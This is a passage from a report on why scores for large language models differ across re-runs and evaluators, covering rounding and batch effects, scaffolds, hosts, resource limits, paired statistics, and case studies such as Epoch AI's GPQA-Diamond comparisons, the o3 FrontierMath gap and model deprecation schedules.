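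Evaluators can also sample at a higher temperature and average many runs, but the average still varies. Yuan and colleagues did this on six of their set-ups. In BF16, the average AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 points with 64. They attribute this variation largely to rounding. However, the FP32 figures were 1.2 and 0.7 points, the second higher than in BF16, so ordinary sampling luck probably explains a good part of the variation in both formats.

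### Why the order of addition changes

Yuan and colleagues write that the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how it schedules its parallel calculations. In the usual version of this explanation, thousands of calculations run at once, and the GPU adds their results in whatever order they finish.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong and quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of it. The author, Horace He, ran one large multiplication, of the kind models use, 1,000 times on a GPU. The results should have varied if finishing order mattered, but they were identical to the bit. He explains that the operations a model needs to produce text rarely, if ever, add numbers in finishing order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore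 return identical outputs.

A user, though, controls only one of those requests. To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum a + b + c + d. If the request runs alone, one part of the chip can calculate a + b while another calculates c + d, and the software then combines the results. If four requests arrive together, each part of the chip can handle whole requests, so it adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The last digits of the sum may therefore differ, even though no information passes between users' requests.

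Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. For his birthplace, 992 then continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

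The team then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These add numbers in the same order for every batch size, so a request's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. The experiment shows that a change in batch size can alter the output of a large model too. It did not measure accuracy, and many of the 80 versions may have been equally correct.

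The two accounts are compatible, because rounding makes the order of addition matter and server load changes that order from one moment to the next. Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware themselves, so their measurements are valid whether or not parallel calculations finish in a random order. Of the two remedies, FP32 reduces the effect of a change in order, while batch-invariant kernels remove one cause of the change.

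Batch-invariant kernels remove only one cause of variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues found that they did not help when the number of GPUs changed. Their own kernels add numbers in a fixed tree order, first within each GPU and then across GPUs, and produce the same bits on one GPU or eight. A different type of chip may still calculate differently, so an outsider who repeats a test on rented hardware can't expect identical text just because the developer used batch-invariant kernels.

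### What repeatable output costs

Standard kernels change their method with batch size because it is faster, so using one method for every batch size is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that adding such kernels to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, caused an average slowdown of 34% on the developers' own workloads.

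Gond and colleagues objected that this slowdown affects every request in the batch. In their example, a server handling 11 requests with standard kernels produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. It works as follows:

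1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in a batch of whatever size it has.
2. It runs the model again over those tokens in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always follow the same order. Checking many tokens at once is far cheaper than generating them one by one.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, throws away the rest and continues from there. The user receives only tokens that have passed the check.

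This works well because mismatches are rare. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction. In the example with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed repeatable output, it was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Gond and colleagues name evaluation as one of the uses that would justify the extra work.

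Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries while the model generates answers, so the standard kernels always run on a batch of the same size. On three large models, CoRun processed between 15% and 324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels. It guarantees reproducible output only when the model weights, hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

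FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in BF16 but converts each piece to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across set-ups.

Most evaluators can tolerate doubling the running time of a few hundred questions. The greater obstacle is that only the company running the server can turn on any of these methods. Someone testing a commercial model through an endpoint cannot control its kernels, its number format or which other users' requests share its batch, so any technique for verifying the company's work from outside has to allow for small numerical differences.

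### Whether one fixed output is worth having

Some researchers think this effort has the wrong aim. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides this distribution. They report that evaluations with one greedy answer per prompt underestimated rare but dangerous outputs, and made models look reliable even though they often failed when the same instruction was reworded.

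This matters most in safety testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 500 attempts at its normal temperature. A greedy run will probably produce a harmless answer, and every repeat will produce the same one. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

But this argues against judging a model by one greedy answer, and output can be repeatable without greedy decoding. LMSYS added a setting for attaching a seed to each request. The seed fixes the random choices, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even at a temperature above zero. An evaluator could take 1,000 samples, record the seed for each, and report how much the answers vary, and anyone with the same system could regenerate them. The evaluator could do the same with reworded prompts.

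Averaging many runs estimates how well the model normally does, while repeating a run exactly can confirm that a particular system produced a particular output. That confirmation helps with finding a bug or checking whether the model has changed. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is very valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, but they would prefer "distributional reproducibility" as the general goal, meaning that repeated runs produce each answer in roughly the same proportion.

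Exact repetition can give false confidence, because a fixed order of addition is no more correct than the alternatives. If model A beats model B by three points on one greedy run, a fully repeatable system will produce the same lead every time, although another equally valid order might have reversed it. Repeating the run in the same order cannot reveal how much the scores depend on that order.

The problem also affects agents, which take many steps and can go a different way at each one. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

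Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs and reporting the average with error bars. For evaluators who can do only one greedy run, they recommend FP32. Fu and colleagues suggest a method that takes less compute than repeated runs: saving the token probabilities from a single run and using them to estimate how often the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied. This may indicate whether a score is likely to be unstable, but it can't replace repeated runs, because a near-tie between words may have no effect on whether the answer is marked correct.

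### Prompts, scaffolds and hosts

People who repeat a test usually change more than the order of addition. They may use a different prompt or scaffold, or another company's servers. Epoch AI tried to measure these differences.

Prompts made little measurable difference on GPQA-Diamond. Two of the four public implementations tell the model to think step by step, and the four also differ in their general instructions. The spread in gpt-oss's scores mentioned earlier, from 74% to 80%, may be chance, since a single run on so few questions has a standard error of about three points, but the spread doesn't rule out a prompt effect of a few points. According to Epoch AI, prompts used to matter more on simple tests, before models learned to reason at length, and they can still matter when an agent has a long task.

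The choice of scaffold had a larger effect, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

The format of the requests sent to a model can also affect its score. Most companies accept requests in a format that OpenAI made popular, but they may offer extra features through their own interfaces. Epoch AI cites a report by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 percentage points higher through its own interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated users. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and they have an interest in persuading people to use the interfaces they recommend.

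To compare hosts, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies, averaged four runs for each and kept everything else constant. The scores differed between hosts for every model, although some models varied much more than others. Besides the cut-off and empty answers described earlier, most of the causes were quite ordinary:

- Some hosts rejected requests that arrived too quickly.
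- Some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do this test properly, and several hosts didn't allow that many.
- A few answers took longer than the ten-minute limit or repeated the same passage until they ran out of space.

Epoch AI's way of counting errors widened the gaps. It retried each failed request up to three times and marked the question wrong if it still failed, so an overloaded host could get a low score even if every answer it returned was good. This method is reasonable for comparing hosts but poor for measuring a model. For its published model scores, Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until the errors are gone.

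Hosts also handled a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. These faults are most common in the first weeks after a release, when buyers and journalists most want an independent score. If an outsider tests a new open model in that period and gets a lower score than its developer reported, a fault in the host may be the cause.

### Memory and time limits

An agent that repairs software can score differently depending on how much memory and time it gets. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The score differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the fewest and the most resources, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred experiments. Anthropic notes that a difference of this size can exceed the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

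gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, says that the model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same across six resource settings. They ran from a strict ceiling at the specified amount to no ceiling at all. Under the strict ceiling, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors.

A strict memory limit causes such errors because agents use memory in bursts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) recorded changes of up to 2.9 GB within one second. If the limit is close to what the task normally needs, the system may kill the agent's program during a burst, and the evaluator records a failure unrelated to the agent's reasoning.

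Time limits have a similar effect. When *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed both the memory limits and the agents' time limits on Terminal-Bench 2, scores rose by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the increase came from a few tasks, such as training a small text classifier, that agents solved reliably with enough time but repeatedly failed to finish within the limit. The clock also runs while the agent waits for a slow endpoint or repeats a failed request, so an overloaded host can lower an agent's score even when the model's output is the same.

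Scores also depend on how evaluators count unfinished attempts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) separates agents' failures on Terminal-Bench into wrong results and timeouts, and reports that the weakest agents failed mainly by running out of time. Of the attempts that ran out of time, 11.8% still passed, because the grader examines whatever the agent has left behind. The analysis excluded the attempts that broke down for infrastructure reasons, which were about 27% of the total. This is sensible if breakdowns affect all agents and tasks equally, but if they are more common on long tasks, the remaining sample is easier than the original test.

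More generous limits do not always make a test more accurate. A buyer may care whether an agent finishes within an hour, in which case the time limit belongs in the test. But results are hard to compare when two evaluators choose different limits and publish under the same benchmark name. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that don't affect the final score. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. It also repaired some tasks and dropped others that had become too easy, so comparing the two versions' scores would not isolate the effect of the new limits.

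### The sources of variation in order of size

The table ranks the largest effects, but only roughly, because the experiments used different tests and models. Some figures are also the most extreme result from a set of comparisons, so a typical effect would be smaller.

| Source of variation | Size in percentage points | Test | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface for sending requests | 23, by the developer's own account | tau-bench | Evaluator |
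| Rounding, in one greedy BF16 run | At least 20 between best and worst of 12 | AIME'24 (30 problems) | Whoever runs the model |
| Scaffold | Up to 11 and 15 | SWE-bench Verified | Evaluator |
| Memory and time limits | About 5 to 10 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Evaluator, except for delays at the endpoint |
| Repeating an agent's run | 2.2 to 6.0 | SWE-bench Verified | Nobody fully, though averaging reduces it |
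| Prompt and temperature | Up to 6, possibly all chance | GPQA-Diamond | Evaluator |

Rounding ranks high in the table because it was measured on a very short test. On MATH500, the standard deviation from rounding was between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which would rank it near the bottom. The table omits the host because its effect varies widely by model and depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variance in results, especially for open models, and it certainly belongs above the prompt.

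Evaluators can deal with most of the large effects by choosing the scaffold, interface and limits deliberately and publishing them. They can worry less about the exact wording of a multiple-choice prompt. When they use someone else's endpoint, they can't control the batch size, the number format, the chips, the host's faults or whether the company changes the model between runs. They can only limit the damage, by repeating the test on different days, trying a second host where one exists, and saving every error message along with the answers.

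Someone who re-runs a published agent test and scores five points lower should therefore compare the scaffold, interface and limits first, and then count the failed requests. If those match, they should run the test several more times, since a five-point gap between two single runs may be luck. Rounding is worth investigating early only if the test has a few dozen questions and the original score came from a single run.

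## Outside attempts to obtain published scores again

An outsider who repeats a test will rarely get exactly the published score. In the example with 200 science questions, the first run scored 85% when counted correctly, and the re-run scored 84%. To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, the outsider has to know how much two scores can differ by chance alone, which depends on the number of questions and on whether anyone kept the mark for each one.

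### How far apart two scores can be by chance

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically lands from the average of many such tests. For a score of 85% on 200 questions, it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, or about 3.6 points. Differences due to chance alone fall within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so two such scores can easily differ by up to 7 points.

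That range is too wide for a re-run. The formula assumes that each run drew 200 new questions from a large pool, and that one draw may have been easier than the other. In a re-run the questions are the same, so an easy set raises both scores. Only the questions that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other can separate the two totals. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is

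√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example, b is 8 and c is 6, which gives √(14 − 4/200) / 200 = 0.019, or 1.9 points. Chance would then rarely move the score by more than about 3.7 points. This method, called a paired comparison, requires the mark for every question in both runs, so two published totals are not enough.

Having the marks for each question can change the conclusion. Suppose the re-run had scored 80%, with the same 14 disagreements, but the model had lost 12 questions and gained only 2. Someone who had only the totals would see a 5-point gap, well inside the 7-point range, and would probably accept it. The marks would also show that 12 of the 14 changes went the same way. If gains and losses are equally likely, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, has a probability of about 1.3%.

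Two scores that are "not significantly different" may still reflect a real difference, whichever formula an evaluator uses. A significance test assumes there is no difference, and a small test rarely produces enough evidence to reject that assumption. If a model became 5 points worse, and one evaluator tested it before the drop and another after, each on their own 200 questions, a comparison of their scores would miss the drop about three times in four.

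An evaluator who wants to claim agreement should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check that every plausible difference is smaller than that. In the original example, the score fell by 1 point, give or take 3.7, so the real change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 2.7. The two runs support a claim of agreement to within 5 points, but not to within 3.

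### Repeating software engineering studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat studies from two 2024 software engineering conferences, ICSE and ASE, using each study's original code. They had to exclude most of the studies before they could compare any scores.

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Ran experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to have complete, runnable code and data | 18 |
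| Turned out to be complete and runnable | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

The team tried to reproduce 18 of the 69 studies and set the other 51 aside on inspection because their code or data did not look complete and runnable. The paper's summary, "Of 69 studies, only five were fit for reproduction", can easily be misread as saying that the team tried all 69 and failed with 64. The figure of 2 out of 69 therefore mostly reflects what researchers share. Only five studies produced scores to compare, which is too few to estimate how often published scores can be reproduced. The sample also wasn't random, since the team chose the seven ASE papers because they had badges for their shared materials.

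The reasons for failure were mostly familiar. Of the 18 studies, six had missing files, six had problems with software library versions, five had faults in the code, five used models that OpenAI had since retired, and four had poor instructions. Some studies had several of these problems. Only the problem of retired models was specific to commercial language models. Across all 85 papers, 35 shared no code or data, and eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

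The team ran each of the five remaining studies up to 30 times, with a spending limit of $500 per study. Four of them cost only $30 to $40 for all 30 runs. To judge agreement, the team used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives random weights to the scores from the repeated runs, calculates the percentiles of the weighted scores, and averages the results over 10,000 repetitions. The team counted a published score as likely to be reproducible if it fell between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, meaning that it looked like one more run of the same experiment.

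This criterion is easier to meet when the scores are unstable. One study reported 75.2% precision for a model that finds security flaws in code. The repeated runs varied so much that the interval was 53.1% to 81.5%, and the published figure passed. Another study, of a tool that sorts computer logs, reported an accuracy of 0.968 on one dataset. The repeated runs gave between 0.971 and 0.990, so the figure failed by 0.003. With a fixed margin of, say, three points either way, the second result would have passed and the first would have been impossible to confirm. Angermeir and colleagues themselves say that the reproducibility of the security study should be treated with caution.

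The two partial successes were the security study, where two-thirds of the results fell within the intervals, and the log tool study, where 25 of 32 did. In the other three studies, the differences were often too large for the choice of criterion to matter. One had reported that models correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages, but the team never got above 56% in 15 runs. Another had presented a method for improving summaries of code, which still helped slightly with Java in the new runs but made the results worse for Python and PHP. In the third, on generating search patterns from descriptions, 5 of 26 figures fell within the intervals.

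The original figures may still have been correct when published. Three of the five studies had not recorded which version of the model they used, so the team had to pick one. The paper on search patterns specified a version from June 2023, but the team ran a later one. The team also chose not to contact the authors, to keep its work independent, although authors can often supply missing details. A large gap therefore shows that a reader would no longer get the published number, but not whether the cause was a mistake or a new model.

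ACM's badges were not much help in predicting this. The "reusable" badge is supposed to mean that reviewers found the code complete, working and well documented. Fifteen papers had it by the study's own counts, although the text also gives the number as 16. Eight of them fell short a year later: four had incomplete materials, three did not work and one lacked adequate instructions. Most of the files the team examined had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers overlooked the problems or the software the files depended on had changed.

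### Eight scores on GPQA-Diamond

Outsiders have had much more success reproducing developers' own benchmark scores, at least on one test. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap (points) |
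|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was exactly one standard error. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The table is good evidence against large exaggerations, since any score that a developer had raised by 10 points would have stood out.

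The comparison is much less informative about small discrepancies. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap had to be about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. At a typical standard error of 2.7, the test would detect a 3-point overstatement only about one time in five. The table also includes only seven self-reported scores. Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used a figure from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is at most a hint that developers use slightly more favourable settings.

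Epoch AI also treated its own score as the model's true score, and it acknowledges that a systematic fault in its method would go unnoticed. Its score is uncertain too, and ignoring that uncertainty makes a gap between its score and the published one look more significant than it is.

The size of the standard error also makes gaps between the scores look less significant. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. If it did so for Opus 4.1, random variation in the model's answers would produce a standard error of at most 0.8 points, yet the table gives 3.2. The rest must come from treating the 198 questions as a sample from a larger pool, which is the right way to estimate how good a model is at hard science questions in general. But the developers used the same 198 questions, so that part of the uncertainty should mostly cancel out when the two scores are compared. Comparing the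 results question by question would be more precise. Epoch AI lets visitors see its marks for each question, but they would also need the developers' marks.

One older score would have failed the test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, which put the reported score more than three standard errors above its own. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. The eight-model comparison left this case out because it used only each developer's best model.

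### Cases where the scores parted

Developers and Epoch AI often publish SWE-bench Verified scores based on different sets of tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses the 484 tasks it could validate on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The missing tasks can change a score by only a few percentage points. If a model solves 72% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between 68.7%, if it fails all 23 missing tasks, and 73.3%, if it solves them all. A larger gap needs another explanation, and the scaffold is the obvious candidate because changing it can shift scores by more than ten points. Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold significantly in February 2026, so even its own scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable. This comparison is becoming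 less important, because OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The best-known disagreement concerns o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. With 290 problems, a score of 10% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

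There were several possible explanations, and they may all have contributed:

- **More computing.** Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more work on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.
- **A different model.** BusinessGhana cites ARC Prize, another organisation that had tested o3 before its release, as saying that the model OpenAI released was a different one.
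- **A different scaffold.** Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one internally.
- **Different problems.** OpenAI had probably used 180 problems, and Epoch AI used an updated set of 290.

The last explanation can't explain the whole gap if the 290 problems included all 180. A quarter of 180 is 45, so o3 would have scored 15.5% on the larger set, not 10%, even if it had failed the other 110 problems. The lower figure in OpenAI's own results makes the computing budget a more convincing explanation. The headline score of 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but customers could not get that score from the system available to them.

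OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini produced a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, compares OpenAI's score of 32%, for a version that could run Python programs, with the 11% that Epoch AI obtained using its own scaffold. The post adds that OpenAI's score on the hardest problems was 28%, almost as high as its overall score. The model did far better on the easiest problems than on the rest when Epoch AI tested it with a lower reasoning setting. A breakdown by difficulty is therefore useful even without results for individual problems, because evaluators whose scores vary differently with difficulty have probably tested the model in different ways. Epoch AI said that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

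Nobody else was in a good position to settle the matter. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* reports that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content, and most of the problems are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page now publishes the full prompt and the limit of one million tokens per problem, which would make a mismatch much easier to investigate. But in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a score on that version can't be compared directly with either of the figures for o3.

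In April 2025, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Its announcement mentioned this, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer. The released model ranked far lower when LMArena tested it, a difference due entirely to which version was entered. On GPQA-Diamond, however, Meta's score for the released model was within 3 points of Epoch AI's, as the table above shows. A developer's score can therefore be trustworthy on one test and misleading on another, even for a single release.

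### Mental health benchmarks and their graders

Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks that measure how well language models respond to people seeking emotional support. A second language model grades the responses for qualities such as empathy and safety, so the score depends on two models, either of which can change.

The results depended on whether the original models were still available. On CounselBench, most of the reproduced scores were within 0.05 of the originals. On MentalBench, scores stayed nearly identical when the team used the original grader, GPT-4o, on the same models. With some other models, including the open models DeepSeek-LLaMA and Qwen-3, scores for qualities such as helpfulness moved by more than 1.0. The team thinks the versions it found behaved differently from the ones in the original study. It asked the original authors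 where they had obtained their models but got no reply. Open models are easier to preserve than commercial ones, but that only helps if someone records exactly which file they used.

The team could not fully reproduce the third benchmark, MentalChat16K, because the companies had retired the models that graded it. Instead, it re-graded the same responses with newer models from the same families. The new graders gave lower scores on nearly all qualities, especially empathy and active listening, while safety scores changed less. Anyone who compared the old and new scores without knowing that the graders had changed would have wrongly concluded that the tested models had become less empathetic.

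Rankings were much more stable. When the team applied the graders from all three benchmarks to the same responses, the best and worst models stayed mostly the same, and only models with similar scores tended to swap places. In SCORE's reanalyses of social science data, the direction of a finding also held up better than its size. A claim that one model is more empathetic than another may therefore hold under a different grader even if the scores change. But the graders are all language models and may favor the same kinds of responses, so their agreement doesn't show that a person in distress would rank the responses in the same order.

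### Tests that government institutes ran together

In most of these cases the outsider had to guess what the developer had done, but government AI institutes have run a few tests together and could look at each other's work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the earliest of these tests, from October and November 2024. Institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

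All three gave the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the way their software picked the final answer out of the text and the limit on how much the model could write. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

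The model's mathematics had hardly changed, but the institutes would have had little chance of discovering this from the three totals alone. They had a reason to look because Singapore's score clearly differed from the other two. If all three programs had shared the same fault, the scores would have agreed and probably nobody would have checked the logs. The UK and US results also remained 1.6 points apart. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 are standard errors, that gap is borderline significant, even when the two runs are treated as independent samples. The US and Singapore had used the same eight examples, but the UK apparently had not, which may explain the gap.

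On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US spent extra time refining its instructions and got an F1 score of 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. F1 combines how much of the right answer a response contains with how much of the response is right. The differences show how much an unchanged model's published score can depend on the effort put into the prompt, and they should not be counted as a failed reproduction.

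Later exercises have tested agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and Intercode. All three started with the same temperature, token limit, tools and 10 attempts per task, and then each varied some of the settings. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and a higher temperature reduced it for only one of the models. The exercise was designed mainly to find out which settings matter, and less to check whether three sites would get the same score.

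"Joint testing" can also mean a division of labour. In the other half of the same exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore ran the main tests and the other countries helped translate the tasks and mark the results. When US AISI and UK AISI examined OpenAI's o1 before its release, they ran "separate but complementary tests". Such work tests more than one institute could alone, but since nobody ran the same test twice, it doesn't show whether the scores can be repeated.

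Agents are also difficult to grade. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the institutes of Singapore and Korea, followed up the work on leaks and noted that human and automated graders may disagree because they see the task and its context differently. For instance, whether an agent should have shared a colleague's phone number is partly a matter of opinion. Two institutes could therefore report different scores for identical transcripts.

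### Why question sets are easier to repeat

To repeat GPQA-Diamond, an evaluator needs 198 fixed questions with their answer options, a prompt, a few settings and a program that extracts the answer letter from the response. An agent test also needs a scaffold, tools, a working computer environment and limits on time and memory. The code behind a research paper often depends on dozens of software libraries that other people keep updating. One broken part can stop the experiment, as Angermeir and colleagues found with 13 of the 18 studies they examined.

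Agents also vary more between runs. In the cybersecurity exercise, one model attempted each of the 79 Intercode tasks 10 times and had both successes and failures on 45 of them. Depending on how often it succeeded on those tasks, two single runs would disagree on 9 to 25 tasks on average. By the paired formula above, their scores could easily differ by 7 to 12 points even if nothing changed between them. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an outsider checking an agent's score should plan for about five runs rather than one.

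Even multiple-choice tests can have scoring problems. Epoch AI found that an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the grader gave no points for those questions. A grader that accepted other formats would have given the same responses a higher score.

Another advantage of popular tests is that everyone knows roughly what score to expect. When Epoch AI sets up an open model on another company's servers, it experiments with the configuration and tries to replicate known scores before it trusts the results. This is a sensible way to find bugs, though it isn't possible for a new test in a research paper, because nobody has published a score to compare with. But it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the published score is right. An evaluator who keeps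 looking for faults while the score is too low, and stops once it matches, will tend to confirm the published figure even if that figure is slightly wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence if the evaluator commits to the settings before comparing scores, and the institutes in the 2024 pilot discussed registering their plans in advance for future tests.

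## What stops outsiders from repeating an evaluation of a large model

The three institutes that tested Llama-3.1 405B together had the same model and questions, and could read each other's logs. Most outsiders lack at least one of these, and what they lack determines which of the five checks they can still do.

### The model disappears

Companies usually offer a model under two kinds of name. A pinned name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, includes a date and is supposed to refer to one fixed version, while a floating name refers to whichever version is current. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the version behind "chat-latest", a floating name, on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. An evaluator who records only "chat-latest" can't tell later which version produced the score.

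A pinned model name helps only until the company withdraws the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models. According to its support pages, it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. For example, it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, but it lists only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

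These schedules cover several of the scores discussed earlier:

| Model | Result that someone might want to check | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 65% or 55% on GPQA-Diamond | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% or 73.2% on GPQA-Diamond | 5 August 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% or 84.5% on GPQA-Diamond | 11 December 2026 |
| o3 | Over 25% or about 10% on FrontierMath | 11 December 2026 |
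| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% or 95% on CORE-Bench | 22 January 2027 |

Outsiders can no longer run Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic to look for the cause of its ten-point gap. Other companies that host Anthropic's models, such as Amazon, set their own retirement dates, so some models stay available there longer.

Withdrawing a model blocks the three checks that need new outputs from it: a re-run, an independent reimplementation, and a replication of a claim about that model. Recomputation and re-grading are still possible if someone saved the outputs. But if the grader was itself a commercial model, as in MentalChat16K, outsiders can't re-grade with the original grader once it is withdrawn too.

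### The model changes behind a fixed name

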